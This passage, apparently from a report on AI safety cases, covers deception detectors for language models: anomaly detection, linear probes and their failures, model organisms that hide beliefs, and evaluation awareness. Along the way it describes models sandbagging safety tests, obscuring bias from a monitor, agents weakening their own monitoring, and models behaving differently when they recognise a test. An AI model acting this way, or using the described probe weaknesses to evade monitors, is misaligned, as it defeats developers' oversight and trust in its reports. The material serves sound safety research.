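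The month allowed for repairs is enough only when harm develops slowly. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed months of work. An attacker who could do serious damage in a few days would finish before the developer responded, and they do not resolve such cases. They also acknowledge that it is hard to build a representative set of test requests when a field offers many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the assumption that attackers who cannot get help with these will not get help with the others. The developer would have to support that assumption with evidence or expert judgement.

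The restriction to novices leaves out well-resourced attackers. In the June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, could significantly help such attackers if it had no safeguards. They can spend longer than a novice looking for a method that works and have good reason to keep it secret, so a reward programme or a search of public forums is less likely to reveal it.

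## Detectors of misalignment in language models

Misuse classifiers flag harmful requests from users. Developers also want to notice when a model misleads them or pursues goals they did not intend, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a safety test so that the developers release it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call this strategic deception, meaning that a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They attribute a belief or goal to a model to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. A capable deceiver's answers could look like an honest model's, so many detectors use the model's activations instead.

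### Normal behaviour for an unusual reason

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed a way to detect deception without any examples of it. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief were going to swap it for a replica or tamper with the cameras, the model might predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to separate the two cases:

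1. Developers collect trusted cases, in which they know that the diamond really stayed in the vault.
2. They find an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces its predictions in those cases.
3. For each new input, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction, and flag the input if it does not.

An ordinary out-of-distribution detector checks whether the input is unusual, whereas this method checks whether the model processes the input in an unusual way. A model may process an unusual input normally, or a familiar one abnormally. Christiano hopes that the method would also catch a model that answers honestly in training only because honesty helps it survive, then gives false answers once deployed. The honest and false answers would have different causes inside the model even if they looked alike.

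Nobody has yet defined "explanation" precisely enough to carry out the second step, and Christiano thinks finding explanations for large models may be impossible. In experiments, researchers therefore use a statistical substitute. They record the model's activations on trusted cases, fit a distribution to those activations and flag new cases whose activations lie far from it.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

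In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the substitute on 96 models they had trained to make mistakes under a known condition. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule if the prompt contains "Bob". In the addition task, the faulty rule accepts a sum as correct if it equals the true sum with the first digit increased by one.

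Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers. They recorded the probes' outputs on easy Alice questions and used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new question's outputs lay from these. This distance can reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose the outputs at two layers each average 0 with a variance of 4, and have a covariance of 3.8 because the layers nearly always agree. Outputs of 3 and 3 have a squared distance of 2.3, but outputs of 3 and −3 have a squared distance of 90. Layers could plausibly disagree like this in a quirky model, because the middle layers usually still represented the correct answer when Bob was in the prompt, while later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output.

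The detector separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an average AUROC of about 0.94. However, every trusted question contained the name Alice, so the detector may have responded partly to the unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made it harder to rely on the name by using 16 names for each character and testing on names absent from the trusted data. In a comparison on one model, Mistral 7B, the same detector did the same or worse on all but one task.

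Detection still worked well on arithmetic, where the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across five tasks. It failed when the task was to judge whether a review was positive, with averages of 0.53 for Llama and 0.49 for Mistral, although the models had learned to answer differently for the two characters. Mallen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect score on that task with some of their probes. The two studies also used different detector features, so the names may not fully explain the difference in results.

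The detectors also flagged Bob questions on which Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer. Under Christiano's proposal, a detector should flag both, because the unusual rule produced the answer in each case. In a safety case that counts only wrong answers as hazards, the alarms on right answers would be false alarms.

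### A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions

A deception probe learns from labelled examples instead of looking for anything unusual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely tested one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its training:

1. The researchers take simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
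2. They present each statement twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. A linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction came first. It ignores the last five tokens, so that it cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a probe to score the tokens of a new response, then combined these scores into one. Their tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, and a catch rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

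*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%, which raised the miss rate from 4% to almost 27%. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it could not have revealed the problem.

### The same kind of probe in new settings

Natarajan and colleagues trained the probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the model had to convince a user of something false, but 0.374 on a collection from MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure models to lie. They also tried 57 other pairs of instructions. The pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each collection after seeing the results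 raised it to 0.797.

They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This could help with a known threat, but developers cannot train a probe this way for a kind of deception they have not foreseen. Probes trained on examples from the test collections themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections, so the activations contained enough information to separate the labels. The general training had not produced a probe that used the right part of that information.

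*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found larger failures with the model Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives results for a linear probe that reads a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question.

| What the model lies about | AUROC | Lies caught | AUROC after training on the same setting |
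|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies in 87% of pairings. In the third row, it detected 76% of the lies but generally gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. More elaborate probes did no better on average. Cooney and colleagues found labeling errors in one of the hazardous-question settings, which may explain some of the failures.

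### What the probes respond to

These failures occur partly because the training examples differ in more than honesty. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The prompts for all three subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests to separate honesty from its usual companions. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers from the characters and true ones from the ordinary assistant. At first, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, the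 correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that the probe rates true answers as more honest.

| How the researchers trained the probe | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
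|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

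The earlier probes in the table scored below chance in the last column, which suggests that they had learned to detect obedience rather than honesty. This matters for oversight because a model might lie to follow an instruction. The new probe's perfect score in that column is weaker evidence than its result with the same prompt for both answers. Von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate honesty from obedience, but the data contained no characters like those in the same-prompt test. They expect that other misleading cues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 when both answers had the same prompt.

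These tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the model is playing a role. This definition is useful in practice because a false answer can harm a user whatever produced it. But a probe that does not flag a model playing a flat-earther may still detect a model that is trying to mislead its developers.

### The shortage of certain examples

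Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such examples, a detector's test score is hard to interpret, whether good or bad.

Some apparent deception may be habit. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or training may have made harsh descriptions a habit. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to change what the model could infer about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changed.

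In other cases, the model may be writing fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including a description of its own posture, which suggests that it was writing a scene. The insider-trading test also gives the model a character to play, a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie, and a lie detector should not flag it.

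Mislabelled examples can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose 100 responses are labelled deceptive, but 90 are role-play and only ten are strategic deception, the dangerous kind. A detector that flags only the role-play would catch 90% of the labelled cases but none of the dangerous ones, while a detector that flags only the strategic deception would catch 10%.

### Ways around the problem

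Researchers could try to detect any statement the model believes is false, whatever its motive for making it. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction.

Labels for deception could also come from a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly clear. But these labels can't show whether a detector works on deception that the model never writes down. Such deception may become more common as models do more reasoning without text.

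Cooney and colleagues answer part of the criticism with 13 "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a known fault in order to study it. One of them hides its belief that the user is a woman. The model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The translation is better evidence that the model holds the belief than the denial alone. They also surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said.

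Detectors that worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. The follow-up probe scored 0.65, and the kind of probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used was close to chance. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only beliefs that appear in it.

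Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is somewhat circular. The researchers can prove that a model holds a hidden belief only if they can already detect it in some setting, so they cannot build a verified example of a lie that nobody can detect.

Researchers can rely less on fictional scenarios if they study agents carrying out real tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but they warn that real cases have more possible explanations and that current models may rarely deceive strategically. Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on complex ones, but developers would still need complex examples that are known to be lies to show this.

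### The five premises when the model may be the adversary

Ordinary testing gives less support for the claim that a model is safe inside its envelope when the model might be deceptive. In Christiano's example, a deceptive model behaves well throughout training because it is being trained. A test that honest and deceptive models would both pass every time cannot distinguish them. Tests can still expose a model that deceives clumsily or has a goal it does not try to hide.

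The monitor's catch rate is also unknown. Almost all the examples of deception were produced by instructions, fictional scenes or special training, and in one study the catch rate ranged from 0% to 99% across settings. A developer could report the rate for each setting, but nobody has a representative sample of deception by a highly capable model with a hidden goal. The general limits on proving a miss rate also apply.

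There is also reason to expect the monitor to miss the cases in which the model misbehaves. A deception probe depends on the model's activations, so it cannot detect deception that has no consistent internal sign. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack although no part of it represents that attack.

Adding a second probe may not help. When Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of activation-based detectors correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so these detectors tended to fail in the same places. Their AUROCs correlated at only 0.60 with those of detectors that estimate how changes to a model's internal activity would affect its answer, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results. A safety argument that relies on more than one detector would have to include the covariance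 between their failures in the hazard sum.

The model itself may break the premise that nobody tries to evade the monitor. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes an OpenAI report that its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An accidental change of this kind can disable a detector as completely as a deliberate one. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade detectors, so their results provide little evidence about a model that has learned to do so. Christiano suggests a test in which the defender commits to a detector before an attacker chooses how to hide a trigger in the model.

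A model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts were likely to occur in deployment. All but Gemma 3 27B rated most sets of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety or machine-learning researcher had written the MASK prompts. The question may have drawn the models' attention to artificial details, so these results do not show that the models notice such details unprompted.

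If models notice that they are being tested, test results may not carry over to deployment. Suppose a model would deceive in 2% of real conversations but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 95% of tests. Developers would then see deception in 0.05 × 2% = 0.1% of tests, or about 3 cases in 3,000 instead of 60. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. The few cases developers found might also differ from those in real use, so the detector's catch rate on them might not match its catch rate in deployment.

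Christiano's suggested fallback is to shut the system down after an alarm and retrain it on the flagged case. This may be inadequate if even a short shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out what the right behaviour would have been. Retraining only on flagged cases could also favour forms of deception that the detector misses. False alarms are a further problem, since probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Smith and colleagues say that developers need good evidence that a detector works before they pause a deployment because of it, especially if they see nothing wrong in the model's behaviour.

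### What developers can claim

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's risk management framework uses MASK, which was designed to measure how readily a model lies under pressure. A good score supports a claim about the model's behaviour on the test prompts, but it does not establish that a monitor would catch a lie once the model is in use.

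Cooney and colleagues distinguish two roles for a lie detector in a safety argument. In the "weak hope", the detector is one of several auditing tools and is useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. In the "strong hope", the argument relies on the detector to support a claim such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far beyond what current methods can do.

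A calculation shows how far their figures are from the strong hope. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal and would lie about it. They ask about the goal once, and the detector does not flag the model's denial. If the detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and is equally reliable on lies and honest answers, it misses 35% of lies and accepts 65% of honest answers. The chance that the model has the goal is then:

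(0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.65) = 5.6%

With a balanced accuracy of 0.82, like that of the language model that read the chain of thought, the chance falls to 2.4%. That appears to satisfy the 95% claim, but most of the confidence comes from the auditors' starting estimate. If they had started at 30%, the same result would leave a chance of 8.6%. Asking the question in 20 different ways would help only if the detector's errors were largely independent. A probe that cannot detect lies about this particular goal may classify all 20 denials as honest.
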